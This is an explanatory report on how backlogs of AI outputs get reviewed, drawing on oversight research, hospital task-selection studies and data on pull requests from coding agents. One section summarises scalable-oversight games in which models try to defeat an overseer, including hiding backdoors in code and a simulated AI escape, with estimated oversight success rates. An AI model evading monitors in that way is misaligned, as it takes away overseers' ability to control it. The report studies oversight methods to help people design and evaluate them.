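Decomposition splits a hard judgment into smaller ones that people can make. A reviewer might check each step of a calculation, or each source behind a report, and combine the results. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) applies the idea to disagreements between AI systems. The systems work together to reduce their disagreement to simple points that the judge can verify, instead of trying to persuade the judge. This approach helped weaker judges.

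Splitting a hard case also gives reviewers less reason to avoid it. If a one-hour case becomes ten six-minute parts, each part looks as quick as an easy case. But reviewers may finish the easy parts of every case first and leave the difficult part undone. With 20 hard cases a day, a team could complete 180 of 200 parts and report 90% coverage without deciding a single case. A team that splits cases should therefore measure coverage by the number of cases decided, not parts completed.

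An output can also fail as a whole even when each part is fine. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* gives the example of a model that correctly carries out every step of a bisection, narrowing in on the answer numerically, when the problem was meant to test analysis. When a step-by-step checker was used to detect such shortcuts, only about 42% of its flags were correct.

Bowkis and colleagues also point out that some parts of a decomposed case will still need judgments on which experts disagree, such as how far one experiment's results apply to a different AI system. Decomposition helps only if those judgments are easier than the original one, which they consider an open question for safety research.

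The other problem is combining the verdicts. They imagine ten research papers that each suggest an AI system is safe but share an assumption nobody has noticed. If each paper has a one-in-five chance of being wrong and the papers are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If all ten depend on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, that chance is at least 5%. A reviewer could check every paper correctly and still be far too confident in the conclusion. This matters more for a report that draws on many sources than for an invoice or a bug fix.

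### Dividing the ratings by the AI's confidence

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind combined a form of deferral with help for the people who receive the deferred cases. They used 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini models, and high-quality raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. Their AI rater broke each sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed with the most common verdict.

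The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time. Ordinary online workers were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the human majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

They then tried nine kinds of AI help on the low-confidence sentences. Only one significantly improved individual accuracy, from about 69% to 73%. It showed people the search results and selected quotations but not the AI's reasoning or verdict. People who saw only this evidence did better than people with no help when the AI was right, and no worse when it was wrong. Showing the AI's verdict along with its reasoning or confidence made people follow it when it was wrong. Another of the nine was a simple debate, which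 showed people one AI trace in favor of the sentence being accurate and one against. It made no significant difference, perhaps because it was twice as long as any other kind of help and people stopped reading.

With evidence and majority voting, people reached 84.5% accuracy on the low-confidence sentences, and the combined system reached 91.3%. Some of the gain over 89.3% may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round with more experienced raters, the combined system reached 90.3% when the raters had no AI help. Showing them the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they reported results on, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

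Making the deferred cases easier to judge does nothing about more than half of the AI's errors. In the reported figures, the AI made about 236 errors, of which about 111 were in the low-confidence sentences. The other 125 or so were in sentences that no person would see under the split. Even with the best form of help, these high-confidence errors make up about three-quarters of the combined system's remaining errors.

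This experiment also avoided the problem that easy-first clearing creates, because the researchers needed verdicts on every low-confidence sentence and counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer. If raters had instead judged only the 60% they found easiest, with 80% accuracy, the team would have reported 80% and might have decided to defer more. But with 58% accuracy on the rest, the raters' accuracy over all the deferred sentences would still have been about 71%.

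### Overseers trained on completed reviews

An organisation that wants an AI critic, or a reward model that scores outputs during training, can train it on the labels from its completed reviews. By day three in the batch of 1,000, easy outputs make up 93% of those labels, compared with 80% of arrivals and 41% of the backlog. Reviewers have seen only about 11 of the batch's 40 errors in hard outputs.

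The labels on hard cases are also worse. If reviewers catch half of the errors in hard outputs, they flag about five of those 11 and approve the rest. A critic trained to agree with them learns to approve the same kinds of mistakes. Weighting each hard review by 3.69, as in the statistical correction, would restore the right mix, but the critic would still have only 54 hard examples, and each wrong approval would also count 3.69 times. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a test set for AI reviewers, argues that human reviews in general leave out whole categories of problems and contradict one another, which makes them poor training data and a poor standard for judging an AI reviewer.

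Validation has the same weakness. Suppose the finished critic catches 95% of errors in easy outputs and 50% in hard ones. It would catch 75% of the errors in a test on the completed reviews, assuming the labels were correct, but 53% of those in the backlog, where nearly all the errors are in hard outputs. If the organisation tested the critic only on easy cases, it would expect a catch rate of 95%.

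Much of the research has a similar limit, because researchers need known answers to score a method. Elasky and colleagues used programs they could run and puzzles with a hidden solution. Jain and colleagues used sentences that good raters could settle. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, notes that the evidence for checking intermediate steps comes mainly from mathematics and code, and that open-ended work by AI agents often lacks correctness labels. According to the survey, it is too early to rank debate, step-by-step checking and similar methods for agents in real use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI lab using such protocols in production.

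### Whether easy supervision carries over to hard cases

The best reply is that training on easy cases may be enough. If a model already has the relevant knowledge, easy examples might teach it what the task is, and it could then handle hard cases without labels for them. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalisation.

Two studies from 2024 made the idea popular. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured how much of the benefit of hard training data a model gets from easy data:

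(*Easy* − *Unsupervised*) / (*Hard* − *Unsupervised*)

The ratio is the gain in accuracy on hard questions from training on easy data, divided by the gain from training on hard data. If a model scores 50% untrained, 60% after training on hard data and 58% after training on easy data, the ratio is 80%. Across four sets of science, trivia and maths questions, it was usually between 70% and 100%. Easy data could be the better choice, because hard data costs more and its labels contain more mistakes. In the batch example, if reviewers catch 95% of easy errors and 50% of hard ones, fewer than one in 700 easy labels is wrong, compared with about one in ten hard labels. But Hase and colleagues saw signs that the benefit of easy data declines when the gap in difficulty between training and test questions is large.

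Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, made a claim closer to what a review team needs. They trained models to evaluate solutions to competition maths problems of difficulty levels 1 to 3, then used them to score solutions at levels 4 and 5. The evaluators were still useful on the harder problems for choosing among a model's attempts and for training it. Sun and colleagues argue that evaluating carries over to harder problems better than solving does, because evaluating an answer is easier than producing one.

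Later work is less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked the questions in six datasets by how well thousands of language models had answered them, and split each dataset into ten levels. They trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Improvements shrank as the gap between training and test levels grew, and sometimes the trained model did worse than the untrained one. They suggest that earlier studies, which used only two or three levels, had mixed easy and hard questions together. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) likewise found that models trained by trial and error on easier problems failed to generalise to harder ones.

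Other results suggest that hard training data doesn't always help. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) found that models that handle images and text did worse on unfamiliar data when fine-tuned on a set with 13.5% hard examples than when fine-tuned on only easy and medium ones. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), models trained on only very easy or only very hard maths problems generally did worse than models trained on a diverse mixture.

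These later experiments trained models to solve problems, not to judge other models' solutions, so they don't refute Sun and colleagues. But they make it risky to assume that a critic trained on easy reviews will work on the backlog, especially if the hard cases are much harder. It seems safer to train the critic on cases of varied difficulty, and clearing the easy cases first narrows that range.

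Kordi and colleagues also found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade or question length, had little relation to difficulty for models. In a review queue, "hard" means slow or difficult for people, so some of the cases reviewers avoid may be ordinary ones for a critic, and some that they approve in a minute may be hard for it. A team can't tell which cases these are without reliable verdicts on some of the hard ones. Bowkis and colleagues argue more generally that if nobody can evaluate the task you care about, you can't measure whether training on an easier task has carried over to it.

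### When the AI is much more capable than its overseer

A method that works today may stop working as the AI gets better and its reviewers don't. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this with games between AI models, in which one player tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to stop it. They gave each model Elo ratings, the system that chess players use, for both roles in each game. The overseer's chance of winning is

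*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E_H* − *E_G*)/400))

where *E_G* is the overseer's rating and *E_H* its opponent's. If the opponent is 400 points ahead, the overseer wins about one game in 11. They then estimated how these ratings change with a model's general ability, which they took from a public leaderboard.

The results differed a lot between games. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. When the task was to find a backdoor hidden in a program, greater ability helped the model that inserted it more than the model that looked for it.

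Engels and colleagues also considered supervision in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. Every stage must succeed, so three stages that each have a 90% chance of success have a 73% chance overall. With the best number of stages and a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for a simulated attempt by an AI to escape. The debate figure is close to the 50% a judge would get by guessing.

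These games are simple, the overseers were models rather than people, and the researchers instructed the opponents to misbehave, so the percentages are poor predictions for a real team. The general decline in success as the gap grew is more relevant. In a queue, the gap is probably widest on the cases reviewers put off, so an average success rate over all outputs could hide a much lower rate in the backlog.

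### An AI reviewer with limited lookups

Lijo tested how much an AI reviewer catches when it can check only part of an output. Each draft was a short brief with nine figures, giving the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up lines in the companies' official filings, and nine lookups covered everything. Lijo planted one wrong figure in each of 25 drafts for each limit on lookups:

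| Lookups allowed | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

The reviewer's first lookup found the erroneous figure about twice as often as a random choice would. Each later lookup added eight or nine percentage points on average.

Finding more errors can make a finished review less trustworthy. Suppose nine drafts each contain one error and the reviewer has nine lookups. If the reviewer spends them all on one draft, it finds one error and leaves eight drafts unreviewed. If it spends one on each draft, it finds about three errors and marks all nine drafts as reviewed. Coverage rises from 11% to 100%, but the "reviewed" label is no longer good evidence that a draft is correct, because about six of the nine still contain an error.

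In another part of the experiment, the reviewer could choose how much to check. Its instructions counted a lookup as 3 minutes and an error that got through as 10 hours, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contained an error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it nearly always checked either everything or nothing, and switched between the two near 4.5%. Lijo then gave it drafts with a true error rate of 30% but said the rate was 3%. It looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Adding an instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In most of those reviews, the reviewer called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

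Easy-first clearing produces this kind of misleading number. On day three, the batch's published error rate is 3.3%, while the backlog's true rate is 12.7%. At Lijo's prices, a reviewer who relied on the published rate would skip the backlog, even though its error rate is well above the point where checking every line is worthwhile. An organisation that uses an AI reviewer on leftover cases should therefore not give it the error rate from completed reviews.

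The experiment was limited to one reviewer model. It also used only planted errors, because the AI that wrote the ordinary drafts made no mistakes in 140 briefs. A more important limit is that every error was easy to confirm once the reviewer looked at the right line. In the 20 reviews where it chose its own lookups and checked that line, it always corrected the figure. The experiment therefore tested only cases that are hard because checking takes effort, not cases where a reviewer can read everything and still not know the answer.

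### A fair test on a real backlog

A fair test would use cases drawn at random from an actual backlog on a given date, including old ones that are about to expire. The method should be tested as it would have existed on that date, so a critic could have learned only from reviews completed by then. Otherwise, it would have labels for hard cases that a real team wouldn't have.

The test also needs better verdicts than the reviewers can give. An organisation might pay experts to spend a day on each case, or wait until later events show whether the output was right. When neither is possible, Bowkis and colleagues suggest two substitutes: tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, and finished research projects whose results the AI hasn't seen. Both are harder than most benchmarks, but they still leave out problems that no expert can settle. If the experts disagree about a case from the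 backlog, it should stay in the results as unresolved, with worst-case bounds, because dropping it would again select for easy cases.

Each case should go to two randomly chosen reviewers, one with the new method and one without, and both should have the same total time, including any time spent reading a critique or a debate. Cases that a reviewer doesn't finish should count as failures, as they did for Jain and colleagues. The results should show missed errors and false alarms separately. They should also include a comparison between the aided reviewers and the AI checker working alone, since people may add nothing to it.

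Such a test would be expensive. It would need about 58 real errors to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the catch rate from 50% to 75%. The day-three backlog of 246 outputs contains about 31, so the team would have to combine two or more backlogs to get the roughly 460 outputs required. At the review times assumed earlier, each group of reviewers would need about 290 hours, and the experts would have to be paid as well. Planting errors would reduce the cost, and Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team use AI to hide errors while another tries to find them. But planted errors should only supplement the natural cases.

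## Do reviewers leave the riskier cases for last?

Nobody seems to have run that kind of test on a real backlog. Most of the evidence comes from records of which case a person took next and how long each case waited. Hospitals have some of the most detailed records, because emergency doctors often choose their patients from a shared list. For AI outputs, the best records come from public software projects. Both kinds of records are good evidence of the order in which people work, but much weaker evidence of how many mistakes are in the cases still waiting.

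### Emergency doctors choosing the next patient

KC, Staats and colleagues (2017), in *Task Selection and Workload*, analysed more than 90,000 visits over two years to the emergency department of a city hospital on the US East Coast. A nurse rated how serious each patient's condition was and added the patient to a list on the doctors' screens. Doctors chose their own patients from the list and looked after 4.3 at a time on average. Wisconsin School of Business' *How Quickly Do You See an ER Doctor?* (2016) gives the example of a doctor choosing between the next patient on the list, who has an undiagnosed abdominal problem, and someone further down with a simple wrist injury.

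KC and colleagues counted patients rated low-severity, 18% of the total, as easy. For each additional patient already in a doctor's care, the odds that the doctor's next pick was an easy one rose by 18%. This effect compounds, so a doctor who picks an easy patient 15% of the time when looking after two patients would do so about 29% of the time when looking after seven.

Favouring easy patients when busy sped things up in the short run, since at the average workload an easy visit took a little over half as long as a harder one. But the doctors who did this most were slower overall. KC and colleagues split the doctors in half by how strong this tendency was. After adjusting for the difficulty of the patients, visits took 5.6% longer with the half that had the stronger tendency, or about 11 minutes on an average visit of 3.2 hours. The researchers suggest that these doctors learned less because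 they saw fewer difficult cases.

There are other possible explanations. The comparison is between doctors and doesn't follow any of them over the years, so doctors who were already slow may have turned to easy patients because they were falling behind. The main finding could also partly reflect who was waiting. If a department normally takes its sickest patients first, the less serious ones will pile up on busy days, and doctors will pick more of them because more are waiting. KC and colleagues adjusted for the number of patients under treatment in the department, which probably removes some but not necessarily all of this effect.

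Even so, this is fairly good evidence that busy people leave riskier cases waiting, meaning those where a mistake would do more harm. Unlike these doctors, reviewers of AI outputs often have no severity rating. They may have to guess the risk from an output's length or topic, so the cases they leave could be long without being especially risky.

### How the published article differs

These figures come from a working paper. The 2020 article, also called *Task Selection and Workload*, uses six years of hospital data and changes several of the results. Fast Company reported some of its figures and quoted one of the researchers, Maryam Kouchaki.

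| | 2017 working paper | 2020 article |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital data | Two years | Six years |
| Effect of each extra patient | 18% higher odds of an easy pick | 8% higher chance of an easy pick (Fast Company) |
| Cost of preferring easy patients | Longer visits, less revenue per patient | Lower throughput once adjusted for complexity, slower learning |
| Laboratory: chose the easy task, busier group and other group | 86% and 61% | 76% and 64% (Fast Company) |
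| Laboratory: proposed reason | Good feelings about finishing | Fatigue and a sense of progress |

The preference for easy patients appears in both versions, but it seems weaker in the later one. Part of the difference is that one figure is a change in odds and the other is a change in probability. If an easy pick has an 18% chance to begin with, raising its odds by 18% raises its chance by about 14%, which is still more than the 8% in the later version.

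In the article, doctors who prefer easy patients appear to complete more work per shift, but they complete less than other doctors once the work is adjusted for complexity. A review team that counts finished cases without this adjustment could easily conclude that the reviewer who picks the easiest cases is its most productive.

The explanation changed more than the finding did between the working paper and the article. In the working paper's main laboratory study, 232 people typed out a page of text, and half of them also counted words in a song. Everyone then chose between an easy and a hard version of a word puzzle. The busier group felt less good about its work, and people who felt better were more likely to choose the hard puzzle. The researchers had expected the busier group to feel more accomplished and to choose the easy puzzle to keep that feeling. They also rejected a sense of progress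 as the explanation in the working paper but accept it in the article. The laboratory work is therefore a poor guide to why people put off hard cases.

Another reason for caution about the laboratory study is that one of the researchers was Francesca Gino, then a professor at Harvard Business School. *Harvard Revokes Tenure From Francesca Gino* (Lee, Mao and Paulus) reports that an 18-month investigation by the school concluded that Gino had committed academic misconduct, and that Harvard ended her employment in May 2025. Gino denies the allegations. In November 2026 a federal judge dismissed all eight of her claims against Harvard without deciding whether she had committed misconduct, according to *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial* (Chavez, 2026). Gino has asked the judge to reconsider one of the claims.

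The findings concern four other papers. *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026) dates them to 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2020, and the 2020 paper is a study in a psychology journal. Nobody seems to have publicly challenged the hospital data or the laboratory study in *Task Selection and Workload*. Gino's three co-authors on that paper say she had no part in collecting the hospital data. They also say she was involved in collecting the laboratory data, and that they never had the raw files for it. The hospital result can therefore stand without the laboratory study, which deserves little weight until someone else repeats it.

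### Radiologists reordering their queues

Radiologists do work that is closer to checking AI outputs, because each of them reads images from a personal queue and gives a verdict. Ibanez, Clark and Staats (2018), in *Discretionary Task Ordering*, studied 2.4 million of these readings. Doctors were supposed to follow a set order but could depart from it. They tended to move up the readings they expected to finish fastest, and to group similar ones together. Doctors with more experience reordered more. (Staats also worked on the emergency study, so the two research teams weren't fully independent.)

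Reordering made the doctors slower, especially when they put the shortest readings first. Chance determined which readings went into which doctor's queue, so Ibanez and colleagues could estimate the effect of reordering separately from differences between doctors and between their cases.

This finding is consistent with the proof that shortest-first gives the lowest average wait, because the proof assumes that sorting takes no time. KC and colleagues think the doctors were probably slower because they spent time searching the queue. If a reviewer on the overloaded team spent 30 seconds looking for each of the day's 80 easy cases, the search would take 40 minutes, or two-thirds of the time needed for a hard case. Software that sorted the queue would save most of that time. Likewise, Ibanez and colleagues found that doctors were more productive when similar readings happened to arrive together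 but less productive when they did the grouping themselves.

The study is good evidence that experts who check things for a living do the quick cases first. But it measured how long readings took and not whether they were right, so it doesn't show whether the images left for later were harder to read correctly.

### The patients left in a crowded hospital

Selection can also change which patients remain in a hospital. KC and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Berry Jaeker and Tucker, who found that beyond a certain level of crowding, stays became longer because the remaining patients had high demands. The changed mix of patients raised the average stay, much as the error rate in the batch of 1,000 outputs rose while the AI stayed the same.

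Taking the easier cases first can also be sensible. In *Who Is Next*, Li, Sun and Hong studied an emergency department in Alberta where patients waiting for a bed elsewhere in the hospital sometimes filled the department's own beds. As those beds filled, doctors and nurses gave priority to patients who would probably go home, because admitting more people would block the department further. In a simulation, prioritizing these patients could improve how the department ran.

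That defence is weaker for a review queue, where an undecided output doesn't take up a bed. It would apply if other work had to wait for the decision, such as when an AI agent can't start its next task until someone approves the last one.

### Paid annotators

Paid annotators would be an even closer comparison, but there seems to be no good measurement of which items they put off when they have a choice. A flat fee per item would give them a motive to put off slow items, because at the review times assumed for the overloaded team, they would earn ten times as much per hour from six-minute items as from one-hour items.

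Annotators in the Urdu exam project described earlier hesitated over some items, marking about 8% of questions as either faulty or ones they were unsure about. But nearly every question went to two people, so these responses don't show which questions annotators would have skipped if given the choice. Assigning items removes that choice, though someone who has to answer may just guess. To detect skipping, an organisation that lets annotators choose would have to log the items they opened and passed over, because those items don't appear in the finished labels.

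### Pull requests that stay open

There is much more data on the code that AI agents submit to public projects. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, Nachuma and Zibran (2026) tallied the outcomes of the same 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents that Russo examined. Projects had merged 71.5% of them and closed 21.6% without merging. The other 6.9%, about 2,300 pull requests, were still open. They calculated decision times only for resolved pull requests, so their figures omit any long waits that had not yet ended.

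A disproportionate share of this backlog came from GitHub's Copilot. Projects merged 43.0% of all Copilot's pull requests, and about 55% of those they had either merged or closed, according to figures in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*. Together, these rates imply that about 22% were still open, compared with about 4% for OpenAI's Codex by the same calculation. Copilot therefore wrote about 15% of all the agents' pull requests but nearly half of the open ones.

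The agents get different work, so this doesn't mean that Copilot's code was worse. Maintainers assign Copilot an issue from the project's list, and it opens a pull request. Developers start Codex from their own tools. Among security-related changes, 81.2% of Copilot's were linked to an existing issue, compared with 2.4% of Codex's. Copilot may get more of the problems that maintainers had already found awkward, and its pull requests may also wait for busier reviewers.

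Nachuma and Zibran found that projects were less likely to merge larger changes, even after adjusting for the agent and for whether anyone had reviewed the change. Receiving at least one review had the strongest link with merging. They take this as a sign that reviewers spend their time on changes that already look viable, which would leave the doubtful ones unreviewed.

### Merges within a minute

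*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports that projects merged 28.3% of agent pull requests within a minute. These changed a median of 68 lines, compared with 104 for the rest, and 7.1% of them touched critical configuration files, compared with 18.4% of the rest. On the face of it, projects merge smaller and safer changes before larger and riskier ones.

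But roughly 98% of the instant merges came from Codex. It wrote about two-thirds of the pull requests, and projects merged 42.9% of its pull requests within a minute, compared with 2.9% for Claude Code, 1.0% for Devin and 0.1% for Copilot. The comparison between instant merges and the rest is therefore largely a comparison of Codex with the other agents, and the differences in size and configuration files may reflect what people use Codex for.

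A few projects also dominate the data. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, 22 of the 2,807 projects supplied half of the pull requests, and one supplied 8,913, more than a quarter. If that project merged its agents' work automatically, it alone could account for most of the instant merges. Agreement among the studies of this dataset is also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they mostly count the same pull requests.

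Like the six-minute merges described earlier, many of these probably had no separate reviewer. They are examples of easy items being cleared first only if the developer read the code before submitting it. Code that nobody read never really entered the review queue, but its timestamps look the same.

The later fall in unreviewed merges also shows up when projects are counted instead of pull requests. Agarwal and colleagues found that 34% of projects with agent pull requests merged all of them without review in May 2025, compared with 13% in February 2026. A project with only one such pull request in a month counts as merging either all or none without review, so these percentages partly reflect the small number of pull requests in some projects. They also depend on what counts as a review. Agarwal and colleagues point out that agents' code gets more independent review than people's if the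 agent is considered the author and the developer who launched it an independent reviewer, but much less if the agent is considered a tool and that developer is checking their own work.

Dao and colleagues have a more useful result for a team that wants to know which cases will be slow. They trained a model to predict which pull requests would be in the top fifth for reviews and comments, using only what was known at submission, such as the number of changed lines and the file types. The fifth that the model ranked highest contained 69% of the pull requests that did get the most reviews and comments.

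Given a random pair of pull requests, one from the top fifth and one from the rest, the model ranked them correctly 96% of the time on later pull requests and 83% of the time on projects it hadn't seen before. Ranking by size alone was correct 93% of the time on later pull requests, but only 65% on new projects. A team could therefore label most of its slow cases when they arrive, which weighted estimates and stratified audits require. The model missed some small changes that looked safe but stalled after a reviewer asked for something that was a matter of judgment. Dao and colleagues also didn't count pull requests as abandoned if they had gone stale without a formal rejection.

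### Security changes

Security changes are the closest thing these records have to high-stakes cases. Projects merged 61.5% of the security-related pull requests they had decided, compared with 77.3% of the rest. The security changes also took much longer, as noted earlier.

Most of the difference in merge rates comes from size. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* divides the pull requests into three groups by the length of their descriptions, a rough stand-in for how much each one does. In the two groups with shorter descriptions, projects merged security changes about as often as others, and decided on both within minutes. Three-quarters of the security changes were in the group with the longest descriptions. In that group, projects merged 53.4% of the security changes and 60.2% of the others, and took a median of 16.5 hours to decide on the security changes, compared with 5.7 hours for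 the others. So security seems to slow reviewers down mainly when a change is large.

Security changes written by people show a similar pattern, but the differences are smaller. Projects in the same dataset merged 79.2% of human developers' security changes and 83.5% of their other changes. The security changes took a median of 7.0 hours, compared with 4.4 hours for the others.

The paper's totals also include changes that were still undecided. Projects had closed 1,130 of 1,293 security changes, leaving 163 (12.6%) open, compared with 6.7% of other changes. Security changes made up about 4% of what the agents submitted but about 7% of what was still open. This is the most direct sign in any of these studies that a backlog of AI outputs was riskier than the outputs as a whole.

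Copilot probably accounts for most of that excess as well, because it wrote 38% of the security changes. If each agent's security changes had stayed open as often as its other work, roughly 150 would have been open, close to the actual 163, so reviewers may not have been avoiding security itself. Whatever the cause, the share of security changes in that backlog is nearly twice the usual share.

### Slow decisions and careful ones

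Timestamps alone can't distinguish a careful review from one that started late, but the comments provide some evidence. Security changes received an average of 2.5 review comments, compared with 1.0 for other changes, and reviewers asked for corrections more often. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* concludes that the extra time was not just idle waiting. The comments show that somebody engaged with the changes, but a reviewer can leave a change untouched all day and then write three comments in ten minutes.

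The time until the first review would help separate the two. Nachuma and Zibran included it in their analysis and found that, among pull requests that received a review, those that waited longer for it were more likely to be merged. They suspect that this reflects how projects set their priorities. Whatever the reason, the finding is evidence against the idea that reviewers put off the worst changes. However, the finding doesn't cover changes that never got a review, which matter most for a backlog.

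If decisions are slow mostly because reviewers are being careful, telling them to speed up would do harm. If they are slow mostly because cases sit unopened, a deadline for starting each case would help. A team can find out which is true by recording when a reviewer first opens each case. This takes little effort, but public pull-request data doesn't include that time.

### Mistakes in the undecided cases

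The hospital and software studies fairly consistently found that busy people tend to take quicker or easier cases, and that small changes tend to get through sooner than large ones. None of these studies measured the error rate of undecided cases, and the outcomes of decided cases are a poor substitute. The undecided cases may contain more mistakes, since a larger change has more places for one.

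Reviewers often reject work for reasons that have little to do with error. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) studied 9,799 agent pull requests that people had reviewed, 37% of which were rejected. They read 353 of the rejected ones and found that only 35.7% had clear signs that the agent had failed, such as failing tests. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, and 33.1% had no visible reason. If these shares hold for all the rejected pull requests, about 13% of the 9,799 were rejected for a clear failure. If every unexplained rejection was also a failure, the figure would be about 25%.

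The workflow reasons included inactivity and replacement by newer changes. Both become more likely the longer a pull request waits. The delay itself could therefore cause a high rejection rate among slow cases, even if the code was fine when the agent submitted it.

A merge doesn't prove that a pull request is correct either. Peralta and colleagues read 364 merged pull requests and found no sign in 79.1% of them that a reviewer had asked for a revision or made one. The agent may have got these right the first time, or the reviewer may not have looked closely.

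Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, came closer to measuring errors. They compared how often merged pull requests introduced bugs, using 2,275 by agents and 2,275 by people, all from Python projects. The agents' code was about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. This is reassuring about the code that projects accepted, but the study did not compare quick merges with slow ones.

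The same method can't measure mistakes in the roughly 2,300 open pull requests. Unmerged code doesn't run in the project, so it never causes a bug there for researchers to trace. Someone would have to read or test the changes directly.

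## How well do people judge the cases that remain?

Reading the roughly 2,300 open pull requests would reveal their error rate only if the readers judged them correctly. People can get a hard case wrong because even experts disagree about it, because they have too little time, or because a queue without easy cases changes how they judge. These causes need different remedies, because extra reviewer hours would help with a shortage of time but wouldn't settle expert disagreements.

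### When experts disagree

Proposals for AI safety research are hard to judge because no quick test shows which of two is better. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten safety researchers to score 135 proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The resulting benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and the task is to predict which proposal in each pair a particular researcher preferred. Other researchers' scores matched that preference an estimated 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched it 60% of the time, and no other AI model, including Claude Opus 5, one of the newest tested, did clearly better than guessing.

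The 77% is weaker evidence for giving people the hard cases than it looks, because it describes only pairs that Baig and colleagues selected for a researcher's strong confidence and a gap of at least two points between the researcher's scores for the two proposals. Before any discussion or selection, researchers agreed about which of two proposals on the same topic was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for the 65 of 353 judgments that a researcher had made with strong confidence.

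An organisation could easily make the same selection by accident. If its experts decided the proposals they felt sure about and set the rest aside, it could report 68% agreement. Agreement on the other four-fifths of the proposals would be about 44%, no better than chance.

Agreement also doesn't guarantee correctness, since researchers can share a mistaken view. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem with SoundnessBench, a set of 1,099 real research proposals, and used labels derived from reviewers' opinions as a proxy for each proposal's soundness.

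Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the reasons for disagreement. About a third came from one researcher misreading the proposal, both finding it confusing, or one not knowing about earlier work. Clearer writing or more time might fix those. Another 44% came from different expectations about how AI systems and techniques will behave, or different views about what makes research valuable, which rereading the proposal wouldn't settle. The researchers spent an average of only ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, so more thought might have reduced some of the disagreement that looks intrinsic.

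Reviewers may also have less to check in future, because models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning (UK AI Security Institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

### What counts as an error

Some disagreement is about the standard, which an organisation can fix more easily. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied AI scribes, which listen to medical consultations and draft notes for a clinician to sign. Three commercial products wrote 565 notes on recorded and scripted consultations. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors, and a panel of AI models then tried to refute each of the 5,898 that seemed important. The panel upheld 618, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one of them. Some notes of telephone calls described a physical examination, which can't have happened. A clinician would recognise that mistake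 if someone pointed it out, but could easily sign the note without noticing it.

The researchers then took 1,295 of the possible errors and changed only the instruction to the AI reviewer. The reviewer upheld 9.3% of them under a strict instruction to refute whatever it defensibly could, and 79.0% under a lenient one. People might vary less, but two human reviewers could still reach opposite verdicts on the same facts if one rejects every inaccuracy and the other ignores those that seem unimportant. A team should rule out such a difference in standards before it decides that a case is too hard for people.

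Fox and colleagues also had clinicians check the results without knowing the panel's decisions. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 errors that the panel had accepted, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. In the same sitting, the physician also judged all nine items that the panel had rejected to be genuine errors, and so said yes to 29 of 30 items. Those nine may well have been real errors, since the panel had rated them important and often rejected items on grounds such as convention. But someone who agreed with every suggestion would have done about as well, so this test, like those with planted errors, also needs items known to be fine.

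### People and AI on the same hard cases

A study in *JAMA Dermatology* compared doctors with AI on identifying skin lesions, with an emphasis on uncommon and difficult ones. McNulty (2026) reports that doctors with more than ten years' experience identified the type of lesion correctly 74.2% of the time, against 72.2% for the best AI model. Doctors with under three years' experience were correct 68.2% of the time, according to Smith (2026). A clinic that sent difficult cases to its newest doctors would therefore probably do worse than the best AI model alone.

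The AI did better than the doctors at separating benign lesions from malignant ones, on a score that weights both equally. It scored 0.82, mainly because it correctly cleared 94% to 97% of the benign lesions. If those figures describe the same model, it missed about three in ten malignant lesions. The doctors accepted more false alarms to avoid missing cancers, which many patients would prefer even though it lowers the score.

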